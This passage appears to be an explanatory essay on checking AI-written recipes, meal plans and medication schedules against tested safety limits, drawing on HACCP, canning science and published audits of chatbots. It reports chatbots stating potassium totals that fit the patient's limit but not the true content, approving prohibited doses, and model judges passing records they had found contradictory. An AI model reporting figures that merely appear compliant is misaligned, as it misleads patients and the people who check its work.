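An expert checking a recipe can concentrate on the steps that matter most. Food manufacturers identify these steps with a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises the US government on microbes in food, sets out seven principles. The first three identify the hazards, the steps that control them and the limits those steps must meet. The other four cover monitoring, corrective action, verification and records.

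### Which steps are critical

In HACCP, a hazard is something biological, chemical or physical that is reasonably likely to make people ill or injure them if nobody controls it, so dryness in a hamburger doesn't count. A critical control point is a step where control is essential to prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Each critical control point has at least one critical limit, such as 71 °C for minced beef.

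The main hazard in hamburgers is bacteria such as *Salmonella* and some strains of *E. coli*, and the cooking step kills them. In NACMCF's worked example, a factory that makes frozen cooked patties must cook them to the equivalent of 155 °F (68 °C) for 16 seconds. A factory might measure the temperature at the centre of the patties directly, or it might control the oven's temperature and humidity, the belt speed, and the patties' thickness and composition.

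Thickness is therefore a safety limit in the second factory, though it looks like a matter of taste in a home recipe. Whether a step is critical can depend on what the cook measures later. A thick patty can stay raw in the middle if the recipe gives only minutes per side, but a cook who puts a thermometer in every patty will just cook the thick one longer.

The factory's 68 °C is lower than the 71 °C for home cooks, but the two don't conflict, because a slightly lower temperature kills as many bacteria if the food stays at it longer. The factory's limit includes both the temperature and the time, so a chatbot that copied the 68 °C into a recipe without the 16 seconds would leave out part of the limit.

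Monitoring means measuring the critical steps during production. Testing the food for bacteria seldom works for this, because results take too long and a sample can easily miss a small number of bacteria. Dairies rely on the time and temperature of pasteurisation instead. When a measurement misses the limit, staff take corrective action by fixing the cause, deciding what happens to the affected food, and keeping a record. The instruction "Fry until the centre reaches 71 °C" has a correction built in that "Fry for four minutes" lacks, because a cook whose thermometer shows 65 °C keeps frying.

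None of this helps if the limit is wrong, like the 54 °C in the hamburger recipe. NACMCF warns that a plan with a faulty hazard analysis will be ineffective however well people follow it.

### Why boiling water cannot replace a pressure canner

Green beans in a sealed jar are harder to check than hamburgers, because the cook can't see or measure whether they are safe. They may contain *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium whose spores survive boiling. In an airless jar at room temperature, the surviving spores can grow and produce the toxin that causes botulism, a paralysis that can kill. Acid prevents this growth, but most vegetables are low-acid foods, with a pH above 4.6 (a lower pH means more acid).

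Heat does not kill all the spores at once. At a constant temperature, it kills the same fraction of the survivors in each minute. *Understanding retort processing*, a review of industrial canning, defines two numbers that describe this:

- The D-value is the time at a given temperature that kills 90% of the microbes.
- The z-value is the change in temperature that makes the D-value ten times longer or shorter.

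After *t* minutes of heating, the share of spores still alive is 10^(−*t*/*D*). Heating for one D-value leaves 10% alive, and heating for two leaves 1%. Canners of low-acid food aim for twelve D-values, which would leave one spore in a trillion. Natural contamination is far below a trillion spores per container, so this leaves a large margin of safety, according to a University of British Columbia food science course on the UBC Wiki.

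A lecture published by IFTPS, an institute for specialists in heat processing, puts the D-value for botulinum spores at about 0.21 minutes at 121.1 °C. For the z-value, *Sterilized Processed Cheese*, a review of heat treatment, gives 10 °C as the usual figure for low-acid foods. The D-value at another temperature *T* is then

*D* = 0.21 × 10^((121.1 − *T*)/10) minutes.

| Temperature | D-value | Time for twelve D-values |
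|---|---|---|
| 121.1 °C | 0.21 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 115.6 °C (240 °F), typical of a home pressure canner | 0.75 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 100 °C, boiling water at sea level | 27 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes |

Spores die about 130 times more slowly in boiling water than at the industrial reference temperature, which is 21 °C higher. Suppose a chatbot gave the right time for a quart jar of beans, 25 minutes, but told the cook to use boiling water. Even if the whole jar were at 100 °C from the first minute, about 12% of the spores would survive. The beans would still be thoroughly cooked, and the lid would probably seal.

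Other published values change the answer, but boiling water is still inadequate. *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, a European Food Safety Authority opinion, equates a twelvefold D-value reduction with three minutes at 121.1 °C, or nearly six and a half hours at 100 °C. *Occurrence, Growth and Survival*, from ACMSF, the committee that advises the UK government on microbes in food, reports a pooled D-value of about 0.17 minutes at 120 °C and a z-value of 10.2 °C, which give a time of about three hours at 100 °C.

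Six and a half hours of boiling is not necessarily safe, because spores survive heat better in some foods than in others. *Development of Bacterial Spore Pouches* tested a related species that researchers use as a stand-in for botulinum, and found a D-value at 121 °C of 3.4 minutes in mashed potato but only 1.0 minute in a thin laboratory broth. A cook who swaps beans for potatoes may therefore need a different time, which can't be worked out from general reasoning about canning.

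The centre of a jar also heats more slowly than the steam around it, so tested times are longer than the nine minutes in the table. To set them, a laboratory has to measure the temperature at the centre and add up the killing effect minute by minute. Official times have not always been based on such measurements. In an old US Department of Agriculture bulletin, Reynolds, Gilpin and Taube remarked that the usual home-canning times came from a "rather arbitrary" extension of commercial ones.

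### Vinegar at 4% instead of 5%

A cook can avoid the pressure canner by making the food acidic enough that spores can't grow, as in pickled beans. Boiling water is then enough if the recipe has been tested, and the critical limit becomes the food's acidity instead of the temperature.

Vinegar for pickling normally contains 5% acetic acid, but shops also sell 4% vinegar, which has about 20 g of acid per half litre instead of 25 g. Adding more of the weaker vinegar does not reliably fix this, because it adds water along with the acid. Ohio State University's *Safe at home* states that only 5% vinegar is safe for canning. Some jars made with 4% vinegar would still have a pH of 4.6 or lower, but a cook can't tell which ones, and the test behind the recipe no longer applies.

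A recipe that lists only "500 ml white vinegar" therefore omits the vinegar's acidity at its most important step. Extra onions or peppers also change the acidity, so NDSU Extension, the public advice service of North Dakota State University, warns against adding them. For tomatoes, the National Center for Home Food Preservation recommends bottled lemon or lime juice from concentrate. It does not accept other juice as equivalent, even if the label gives 5% acidity, because nobody routinely checks that figure.

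Adding vinegar can also make a recipe seem safer than it is. A spoonful in a jar of plain beans does not turn them into pickles, and UW–Madison Extension (2022) warns that adding vinegar to fresh vegetables does not permit a shorter processing time.

### A recipe checked step by step

Here is a recipe for canned green beans with errors of the kind a chatbot might make.

1. Wash and trim 4 pounds of green beans and cut them into short pieces.
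2. Pack the raw beans into two quart jars, leaving an inch of space at the top.
3. Add a teaspoon of salt to each jar.
4. Add a tablespoon of vinegar to each jar for safety.
5. Cover the beans with boiling water, keeping the inch of space, and screw on the lids.
6. Process the jars in a pressure canner at 11 pounds for 20 minutes.
7. Turn off the heat, let the pressure fall by itself, and store the cooled jars in a cupboard.

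To check a recipe, the cook first identifies the steps where a mistake could make someone ill. For each one, the cook looks up the tested limit and the conditions under which it applies, then compares both with the recipe. Zepp, Hirneisen and LaBorde (2020), food safety specialists at Penn State, provide a suitable table for snap beans (green beans).

| Step | Critical? | Tested limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
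| 1 and 3 | No | None needed | Pass |
| 2 and 5 | Yes, jar size and filling affect how fast the centre heats | An inch of space; jar size sets the time in step 6 | Pass |
| 4 | Only if the vinegar replaces heat | No shorter time for added vinegar | Harmless, but "for safety" is misleading |
| 6, time | Yes | 25 minutes for quarts, 20 for pints | Wrong |
| 6, pressure | Yes | 11 to 14 pounds on a dial gauge and 10 or 15 on a weighted gauge, depending on altitude | Incomplete |
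| Before 6 | Yes | Let steam escape for 10 minutes before closing the vent | Missing |
| 7 | Yes, slow cooling is part of the tested process | Let the pressure fall naturally | Pass |

The 20 minutes is a tested time for green beans in the smaller jar, so a checker who searched for "green beans, pressure canner, 20 minutes" would find good sources that seemed to confirm it. The recipe is five minutes short for the larger jar, and those minutes probably account for more than a fifth of the killing effect, because the centre of the jar is hottest towards the end.

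The recipe also gives a pressure of 11 pounds per square inch without mentioning the altitude or the type of gauge. That pressure is right for a dial gauge up to 2,000 feet above sea level, but Denver, at about 5,280 feet, needs 13 pounds according to Zepp and colleagues' table. At 11 pounds, the thinner air there would leave the steam at about 113 °C, compared with 116 °C at sea level, and based on the z-value, the spores would survive about twice as long.

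A missing venting step is the easiest fault to overlook because the recipe contains no wrong number to notice. Without venting, air trapped in the canner makes the steam cooler than it should be at the pressure shown on the gauge. A table of times and pressures won't reveal the omission, so the cook has to compare the recipe with a complete tested procedure. According to Mississippi State University Extension, a tested recipe includes the ingredient measurements, jar size, and processing time and temperature, among other things.

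The safest rule is to count a critical step without its limit as an error, even if everything in the step is true. The person following the recipe may not know the number or realise that one is needed. The rule will produce some false alarms, such as when an experienced canner already knows the altitude and gauge, but these are easy to resolve.

All three faults belong to step 6 if the missing vent counts against the step that comes too early. A checker that found only the wrong time would flag step 6 and score 100% recall, but a cook who then changed 20 minutes to 25 would still have an unsafe recipe. A good check of a step like this has to list every limit separately.

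### Audits of AI-written plans

In a survey by Food Safety Magazine, people in the food industry reported already using chatbots to draft and revise HACCP plans and standard procedures. Most respondents who answered a question about measurable improvements reported some, nearly always time savings. The magazine found little hard data linking the chatbots to safer food.

The University of Idaho has published two small audits. *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (Verburg-Hamlett, 2024) tested ChatGPT on a hazard analysis for raw milk, a policy on good manufacturing practices and a cleaning procedure for a food mixer. Some answers were promising and others fell well short. *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (Verburg-Hamlett, February 2026) tested GPT-4o on three documents that support a food safety plan. A correct section earned one point, a potentially misleading one half a point and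 an incorrect one nothing, though many sections received 0.75.

| Document | Score | A notable fault |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for suppliers | 82.1% | No question about which major allergens a product contains |
| Pest-control programme | 86.1% | Bait stations inside the plant |
| Internal audit policy | 97.7% | Wording that suggests a yearly audit of key areas only |

An average score can obscure a serious error like the indoor bait stations. Bait stations usually contain poison, and Verburg-Hamlett called the indoor placement a critical inaccuracy because only live traps belong inside a food plant. The section with this error still earned half a point. Another section also lost half a point, for naming the pest-control company in the policy, which would mean revising the document whenever the company changed. Placing poison near food therefore lowered the score no more than creating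 extra paperwork. Even if the section with the bait stations had earned nothing, the programme would have scored about 81%.

A different scoring rule would deal with this. In *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI dietary advice in stages, where a good average can't make up for a severe failure. A single credible severe failure with no effective safeguard would restrict that use of the system until developers found the cause and tested again. A system that gave actionable advice without essential safety information would not move on to the next stage. The approach is similar in principle to HACCP, but the proposed thresholds still need testing.

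The Idaho scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and one expert, who knew that a chatbot had written the documents, graded one answer to each prompt. The grades also depended on that expert's view of good practice. For example, Verburg-Hamlett marked a ban on pesticide use during production as incorrect because plants often run around the clock and apply some sprays to walls and doorways, but such a ban can be impractical without endangering anyone. The bulletin also misstates the last score as 10.75 points out of 10, although the percentage fits a total of 11.

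### Meal plans for dialysis patients

A better-designed audit looked at meal plans for people on hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood because the kidneys no longer can. These patients have to limit potassium and phosphorus, since too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat and too much phosphorus can damage bones and blood vessels. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) invented 50 patients from national statistics and asked four chatbots for a one-day meal plan for each. Every prompt gave the patient's limits, such as no more than 2,900 mg of potassium, and asked for the nutrient content of each meal.

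The researchers then compared the chatbot's totals with the limits in the prompt and with standard nutrition databases. Three reviewers also read each plan and decided by majority whether it contained faults such as vague instructions.

| Chatbot (early 2025) | Stated potassium met the limit, within 10% | Stated potassium matched the databases, within 10% | Plans with vague instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
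| ChatGPT o3-mini | 96% | 40% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 10% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100% | 8% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 | 76% | 20% | 8% |

Claude and Gemini were given the patient's potassium limit in the prompt and always reported a total that fitted it, but that total was close to the true content in only about one plan in ten. A patient who checked the printed total against the limit would have approved nearly every plan, whether or not the total was accurate.

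All four chatbots underestimated potassium and phosphorus on average, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. A plan with underestimated amounts may still have been within the limit. Xu and colleagues note that household measures, recipe yields and regional differences between databases can affect such a comparison, so some of the mismatches may come from how the reviewers matched foods to database entries. However, random mismatches would be as likely to make a chatbot's figure look too high as too low, so they are a poor explanation for four chatbots erring in the same direction.

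The vague instructions included a homemade shepherd's pie with no method. Between 20% and 70% of plans, depending on the chatbot, also listed a composite food such as "Chinese bun" without its ingredients. A dialysis patient can't work out the potassium in a bun without knowing what is in it. Plans for patients who wanted a particular cuisine had about twice as many of these faults as other plans, averaging 1 per plan compared with 0.48.

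The reviewers found no hallucinations, which they defined as coherent statements that were false or illogical, in any plan. They assessed the nutrient figures separately, so this result does not contradict the database comparison. It does suggest that careful reading is a poor way to find a wrong potassium figure. These chatbots are now old, and Shi and colleagues expect that access to better sources would help.

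### How often ordinary recipes are dangerous

No study appears to have measured how often ordinary AI recipes contain a dangerous step. Such a study would be especially useful for home canning, where there are warnings but no published test. Oklahoma State University Extension (2026) advised cooks in July to use research-based sources instead of AI-generated preserving recipes. The advice is sensible because the limits are so narrow, but it doesn't show how often AI recipes are wrong.

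Such a study would have to be fairly large. If one recipe in 100 contained a dangerous step, a random sample of 50 would have a 61% chance of including no dangerous recipes. Researchers would need about 300 recipes with no dangerous steps before they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, which is difficult when a recipe leaves out a temperature.

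NC State University's *Cookbooks Give Readers (Mostly) Bad Advice On Food Safety* describes an audit of recipes with raw meat, poultry, seafood or eggs in 29 bestselling cookbooks. In 1,497 of these recipes, a cook could check with a thermometer that the food was done. Only 123 of them, or 8%, gave an end temperature, and 34 of those temperatures were unsafe.

If every missing limit counts as an error, 94% of these cookbook recipes fail. Many of the failures are probably false alarms, since a stew that simmers for three hours gets hot enough whether or not the recipe gives a temperature. But nearly all the recipes gave another sign that the food was done, and none of those signs was reliable. The most common was cooking time, but the time needed depends on the size of the dish, its starting temperature and the oven. Others included colour, texture and "cook until done".

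AI recipes can match this baseline without being flawless. A chatbot that always gave an end temperature and got 90% of them right would supply a correct one about 15 times as often as the cookbooks did. It would also give a wrong one in 10% of recipes, compared with about 2% in the cookbooks. Which is better depends on what cooks do when a recipe has no temperature. A cook who would look it up is worse off with a confident wrong number, but one who would judge the chicken by its juices may be better off with the chatbot. The cookbook audit is several years old, and nobody has run the same count on recipes from a current model.

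Readers' opinions can't replace checking a recipe against tested limits. *AI Recipe Blog Is Evaluated Similarly to a Recipe Blog* (2025) reports an experiment at Utah State University in which 456 students rated a recipe blog by nutrition students and 492 rated one written mostly by GPT-4. The two groups gave similar ratings for ease, preparation time and common ingredients, and were about equally likely to plan to use the blog they rated. The student blog scored slightly better on cost, perhaps because the researchers chose some dishes with expensive ingredients, such as salmon, for the AI blog.

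The researchers edited some of the introductions but left the AI's ingredients, amounts and cooking times unchanged. They did not cook the recipes or ask the participants to. The experiment therefore measured whether a recipe looked usable, and a recipe with a wrong temperature can still look usable. One student wrote of the AI blog, "If I wasn't told, I wouldn't know". About 43% of participants said that learning a blog was AI-generated would not affect whether they used it, and about as many said it would make them less willing to use it. In their comments, many wanted a person to have created or tested the recipes.

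## Medication schedules and what a second check catches

People with rheumatoid arthritis or severe psoriasis usually take low-dose methotrexate once a week. Taking the same tablets every day can kill them. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, give the example of a prescription that reads "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly", which someone enters with "daily" in place of "weekly". The drug, dose and route are still right, but the patient gets 140 mg a week instead of 20.

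The error is much older than chatbots. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* describes a 2000 inquiry by Britain's National Health Service, which made 28 recommendations after a patient died from accidentally taking a higher dose every day. *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* notes that this overdose counts as a "never event" because it is preventable in theory, but that many pharmacists have come across one. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of Danish registers that found 173 methotrexate errors, nine of them fatal.

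*Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg of methotrexate on five days in a row and developed mouth sores and blisters. Checking the dose alone would not reveal the mistake, because 15 mg is a normal weekly amount.

### What a schedule has to get right

| Field | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Drug | Hydralazine, for blood pressure, in place of hydroxyzine, for itching |
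| Dose | 10 mg where the prescription has 1.0 mg |
| Unit | 40 milligrams of potassium chloride instead of 40 milliequivalents, which is about 75 times as much |
| Route | A nitroglycerin tablet swallowed instead of dissolved under the tongue |
| Frequency | Methotrexate daily instead of weekly |
| Duration | A five-day course of antibiotics with no end date |
| Interactions and duplicates | Paracetamol alongside a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol |
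| Kidney function | The full dose of a drug that failing kidneys clear slowly |
| Weight | An adult dose for a toddler |

Anyone who has the original prescription can check the schedule's drug, dose, unit, route, frequency and duration against it word by word. But a schedule can match the prescription exactly and still be dangerous, because checking for interactions or adjusting the dose for kidney function and weight requires facts about the patient that may not appear in the schedule.

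### Audits of dosing advice

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. According to the product labels, the answer was yes to 74 questions and no to 114. The other 42 left out a necessary fact or called for clinical judgement.

The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. Overall accuracy varied much less, from 44.8% to 62.2%, and was a poor guide to safety. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were about equally accurate, at 53.0% and 54.3%, but Qwen approved 14.0% of prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini 48.2%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, but it did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

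Not every false approval is dangerous. Seven 500 mg caplets of Tylenol Extra Strength, an American brand of paracetamol, contain 3,500 mg. Taking that much in a day exceeds the label's limit of 3,000 mg but not the general adult maximum of 4,000 mg.

Asking the same model again is a poor check. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, gave its most common answer 94% of the time over five attempts, but that answer was right for only 55% of the questions.

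Kousar and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt. A reminder to check the strength, timing and missing facts reduced false approvals in all eight models. GPT-5.4-mini's false approvals fell to zero, but it answered "ambiguous" so often that it got only about 31 of the 188 answerable questions right. Supplying the label's dosing facts made all eight models more accurate. However, even with the correct limits in the prompt, the median rate of false approvals did not change, and six of the models became worse at noticing that a question lacked information.

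Kidney disease makes dosing much harder. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots in mid-2025 for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys. Agreement with doses from the medical literature averaged 63% and ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. When one investigator put the same questions to ChatGPT three times, the highest daily dose was on average 469% higher than the lowest.

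The cases were difficult, and experts also disagree about them. Claude's answers agreed with the literature 69% of the time but with LexiComp, a drug reference that hospitals use, only 28% of the time. But disagreement among experts cannot explain why one chatbot gave such different answers to the same question.

One of the patients was a 10 kg toddler whose blood was passing through a filtering machine. In one answer, Claude recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day, at most half the 800–1,200 mg the literature supports. It also described this dose as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, which would be more than 3,000 mg a day. A nurse with a calculator could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about meropenem, but would still have to look up the right dose.

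An audit of older models suggests that advice gets worse for the patients who most need a dose adjustment. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) scored 1,600 answers from October 2024 about the medication of 100 elderly patients. For three of the four chatbots, quality fell and potential harm rose as kidney function declined. The quality score also rewarded references, completeness and disclaimers, and only 8 of its 21 points were for correct dosing, so an answer with a dangerous dose could earn more than half the marks.

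*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested how well four models detected errors in 60 prescriptions for children. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four models were right in both test languages on only 23 prescriptions.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that 48.3% of the system's failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm. One was potentially severe: the system advised stopping verapamil immediately without recognising that the patient needed it to control their heart rate.

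People also make many dosing errors. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports errors in 26.1% of 545 children's prescriptions in Saudi Arabia. The cases and definitions differ too much to say whether chatbots do better or worse.

### Harm from missing steps

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, found that severe errors were mostly omissions. Its test used 100 real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. An error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action agreed.

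Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical references made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

Some suggested actions were also harmful. After a patient had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion with precautions, while GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it.

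*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models. On its harm scale, Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for harmful actions, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09.

The share of omissions depends partly on the grading. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. A patient with a printed schedule is less likely to fill such gaps. If the schedule for a new drug omits a blood test after two weeks, the patient probably won't know to ask for one.

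### A carbohydrate estimate that sets an insulin dose

Many people with type 1 diabetes calculate their mealtime insulin by dividing the grams of carbohydrate in the meal by a personal ratio. At one unit per 10 g, a meal with 60 g needs 6 units. If a chatbot estimates 80 g, the person injects 8 units, and their blood sugar may fall dangerously low. A checker who looked only at the insulin calculation would miss the wrong carbohydrate estimate, because the division is correct.

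*Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) compares the four chatbots' carbohydrate estimates, based on descriptions of 124 meals, with values that three clinicians worked out from nutrition databases.

| Chatbot (late 2025) | Average difference from clinicians | Errors above 10 g, all meals | Errors above 10 g, meals with over 50 g |
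|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | −0.3 g | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 g | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.1 g | 10.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −2.6 g | 11.3% | 45.8% |

Zagaroli and colleagues conclude that the average deviations were clinically acceptable. Claude's average was −2.6 g, or about a quarter of a unit of insulin at the ratio above. However, people dose insulin for individual meals, and overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. The study's 95% limits for Claude's errors ran from 25 g too low to 20 g too high, or from 2.5 units too little to 2 units too much. In meals with more than 50 g, its typical error was 18.5 g, nearly 2 units.

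There were only about 24 of these larger meals, so the percentages in the last column are rough. The test was also easier than real use because the descriptions included exact weights, such as 80 g of pasta. Someone who guesses the size of a portion adds their own error to the chatbot's.

### Rules that stop the software

Amazon Pharmacy gave a language model a much narrower task. Its system, MEDIC, helps technicians turn a doctor's instructions into directions that a patient can follow. As Pais and colleagues explain, it works in three stages:

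1. Fixed rules standardise the doctor's abbreviations and wording.
2. A small language model picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information.
3. A program assembles these parts into a direction and checks them against a drug catalogue.

The program stops if a part conflicts with the catalogue, a field has more than one value, a dose has no verb, the frequency is missing, or a tablet or capsule has no dose. A technician then has to write the direction without a suggestion.

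Pais and colleagues tested MEDIC on 1,200 prescriptions against a model trained on 1.5 million past directions. They counted near-misses, which are errors that someone catches before they reach the patient. Overall, the other model would have caused 1.51 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions that MEDIC completed, however, the other model would have caused 0.58 times as many. MEDIC's overall advantage came from stopping on the remaining prescriptions, where the other model still wrote directions.

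An early version of Claude, given ten examples, would have caused 4.38 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. One of its errors added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime.

The model trained on 1.5 million directions also scored slightly higher than MEDIC on standard measures of similarity to the pharmacists' wording. Those measures are a poor test of safety, because "every 4 hours" and "every 12 hours" differ by only one word.

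When Amazon Pharmacy put MEDIC into use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with its previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. An error counts as a near-miss only if a pharmacist catches it, so the number would also fall if pharmacists trusted the new directions more and read them less carefully.

MEDIC can also compare what a technician types with what the doctor wrote. It flagged 95.1% of past errors in an offline test, but Pais and colleagues report that its performance differed in live use, partly because of unpredictable human behaviour and poor data. The comparison should catch a technician who types "daily" instead of "weekly". If the doctor wrote "daily" by mistake, the two versions would match, and only a separate rule about methotrexate would catch the error.

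Fixed rules and model judges tend to miss different errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 single errors in the work of AI agents that look up patient data and place medical orders, then had a rule-based program and six model judges look for them.

| Planted error | Found by the rules | Found by most of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
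| Changed unit | 30% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All errors, including three other kinds | 71% | 87% |

Together they found 97%. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 cases in which the agent skipped a laboratory test, because it checked only the final order.

This combination may be harder to use elsewhere because the rules suited a fixed set of tasks, and a hospital would need new ones for other kinds of orders. Ghafouri also estimates that if 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

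### Whether people catch the wrong step

Even doctors who are looking for an error often miss it. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or with one planted error. In one, a woman with painful, stiff hands receives methotrexate when the right drug is prednisone. Two doctors reviewed 569 of the texts. They correctly judged whether a text contained an error in 80% and 72% of cases, but correctly identified the wrong sentence, or recognized that there was none, in only 66% and 67%.

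A doctor who never flagged anything would have scored about 49% on both measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best 2024 model at finding errors, scored 70% and 66%, close to the doctors' scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58% and 35%, so it often flagged a problem but picked the wrong sentence. Newer models would probably do better. *MedErrBench* (2026) points out that MEDEC covers only one language and a limited range of errors.

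Hospitals and pharmacies often ask a second person to check high-risk drugs. In an independent check, that person works out the dose from the prescription and the patient's details before seeing the first person's answer. In a primed check, they see the first answer and decide whether it looks right. An independent checker can still make the same mistake, but the first answer is less likely to be the cause.

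Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a primed check in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions, 62 of them faulty. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked without help and the other worked with alerts from a language model that had the relevant package inserts.

| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions found | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged |
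|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 (55%) | 9 of 151 (6%) |
| Model alone | 62 of 62 (100%) | 15 of 151 (10%) |
| Pharmacist with the model's alerts | 61 of 62 (98%) | 5 of 151 (3%) |

A pharmacist working alone missed 45% of the faulty prescriptions. If two pharmacists worked independently and their misses were unrelated, about 20% would get past both. One pharmacist who saw the model's alerts first missed 2%, so seeing them first helped.

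But the model had found every faulty prescription, so the pharmacists never had to catch an error that it had missed. They mainly removed false alarms, and they also dismissed one correct alert. The average review took 1.12 minutes with alerts, compared with 2.33 without. Alerts may simply save time, or the pharmacists may have read the rest of the prescription less carefully. Deliberately leaving out some of the correct alerts would show which. The result is also weak evidence about doses, since 51 of the faulty prescriptions had a drug that didn't suit the diagnosis and only 11 had a wrong dose.

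Unlike a finished schedule, an alert also tells the pharmacist where to look. A schedule that lists methotrexate "daily" has no such flag, and its neat layout may even suggest that someone has already checked it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which doctors used a model's drafts to answer patients' messages. The doctors' replies became more like the drafts, which suggests that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment. A small number of the drafts could have led to severe harm or death if sent unedited.

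People can also ignore good advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. If they had included everything it suggested, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did alone. A doctor who overlooks a useful blood test suggested by the model could still copy a wrong dose from it. The study doesn't rule out this kind of automation bias, because the researchers did not plant wrong advice to see who would accept it.

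Models that check other models can have a similar problem. Ghafouri's judges became worse at finding misreported values when they were given the agent's reasoning as well as the patient's data. The gap between how often they flagged faulty and correct records shrank by 18 percentage points. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had identified a value that contradicted the record and passed it anyway. Wu and colleagues found that review by a different model improved plans by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, although the choice of final reviewer had a larger effect.

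A separate calculation is therefore a sensible check for a dose. The checker would use the prescription, the patient's weight and kidney function, and a trusted drug reference to write down a dose and frequency before seeing the AI's schedule. A simple program could then compare the two. None of these studies tested this on AI-written schedules, but there is some evidence that a dedicated dosing tool helps. In *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, a randomised trial of simulated resuscitations of children, staff gave a wrong dose 51.5% of the time with conventional methods and 26.4% with a dosing app. The share of doses that were more than 10% off fell from 36.2% to 15.5%.

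## Grading whole procedures with model judges

A simple program can compare two doses because both are numbers, but whole procedures are harder to compare because people can word a correct one in many ways. The method that needs the least computation counts the words or short phrases that two versions share, as the standard scores BLEU and ROUGE do.

The overlap score fails for the hamburger recipe. A correct version, with 71 °C in step 8, has 89 words, and the dangerous version, with 54 °C, shares 88 of them, or 99%. Another version with the right temperature, but with step 10 worded as "Place each patty in a bun and add salad", shares only 83, or 93%. The score therefore ranks the dangerous recipe above a safe one.

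Another measure that takes little compute is the probability that a model assigns to the text of a correct procedure. Chang and colleagues found this unreliable too. They ranked nine versions of one 32-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of training, by this probability and again by how often each version wrote valid procedures. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23.

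Human readers are more reliable but expensive. Chang and colleagues paid three people about $3,600 to label 200 procedures, while GPT-5 can judge 7,000 for about $15. Their system, How2Everything, therefore uses a model judge that checks for critical failures instead of shared words.

### From web pages to a test

Chang and colleagues started with 980,000 tutorial pages on 14 topics, from food to law. They turned these into procedures in five stages, using simple rules for stage 2 and GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, for the rest:

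1. Extract a goal and an ordered list of steps from each page that contains them.
2. Remove procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, or with a lot of repetition.
3. Remove procedures that depend on a particular product or website, involve a computer interface, have no fixed order or make no sense.
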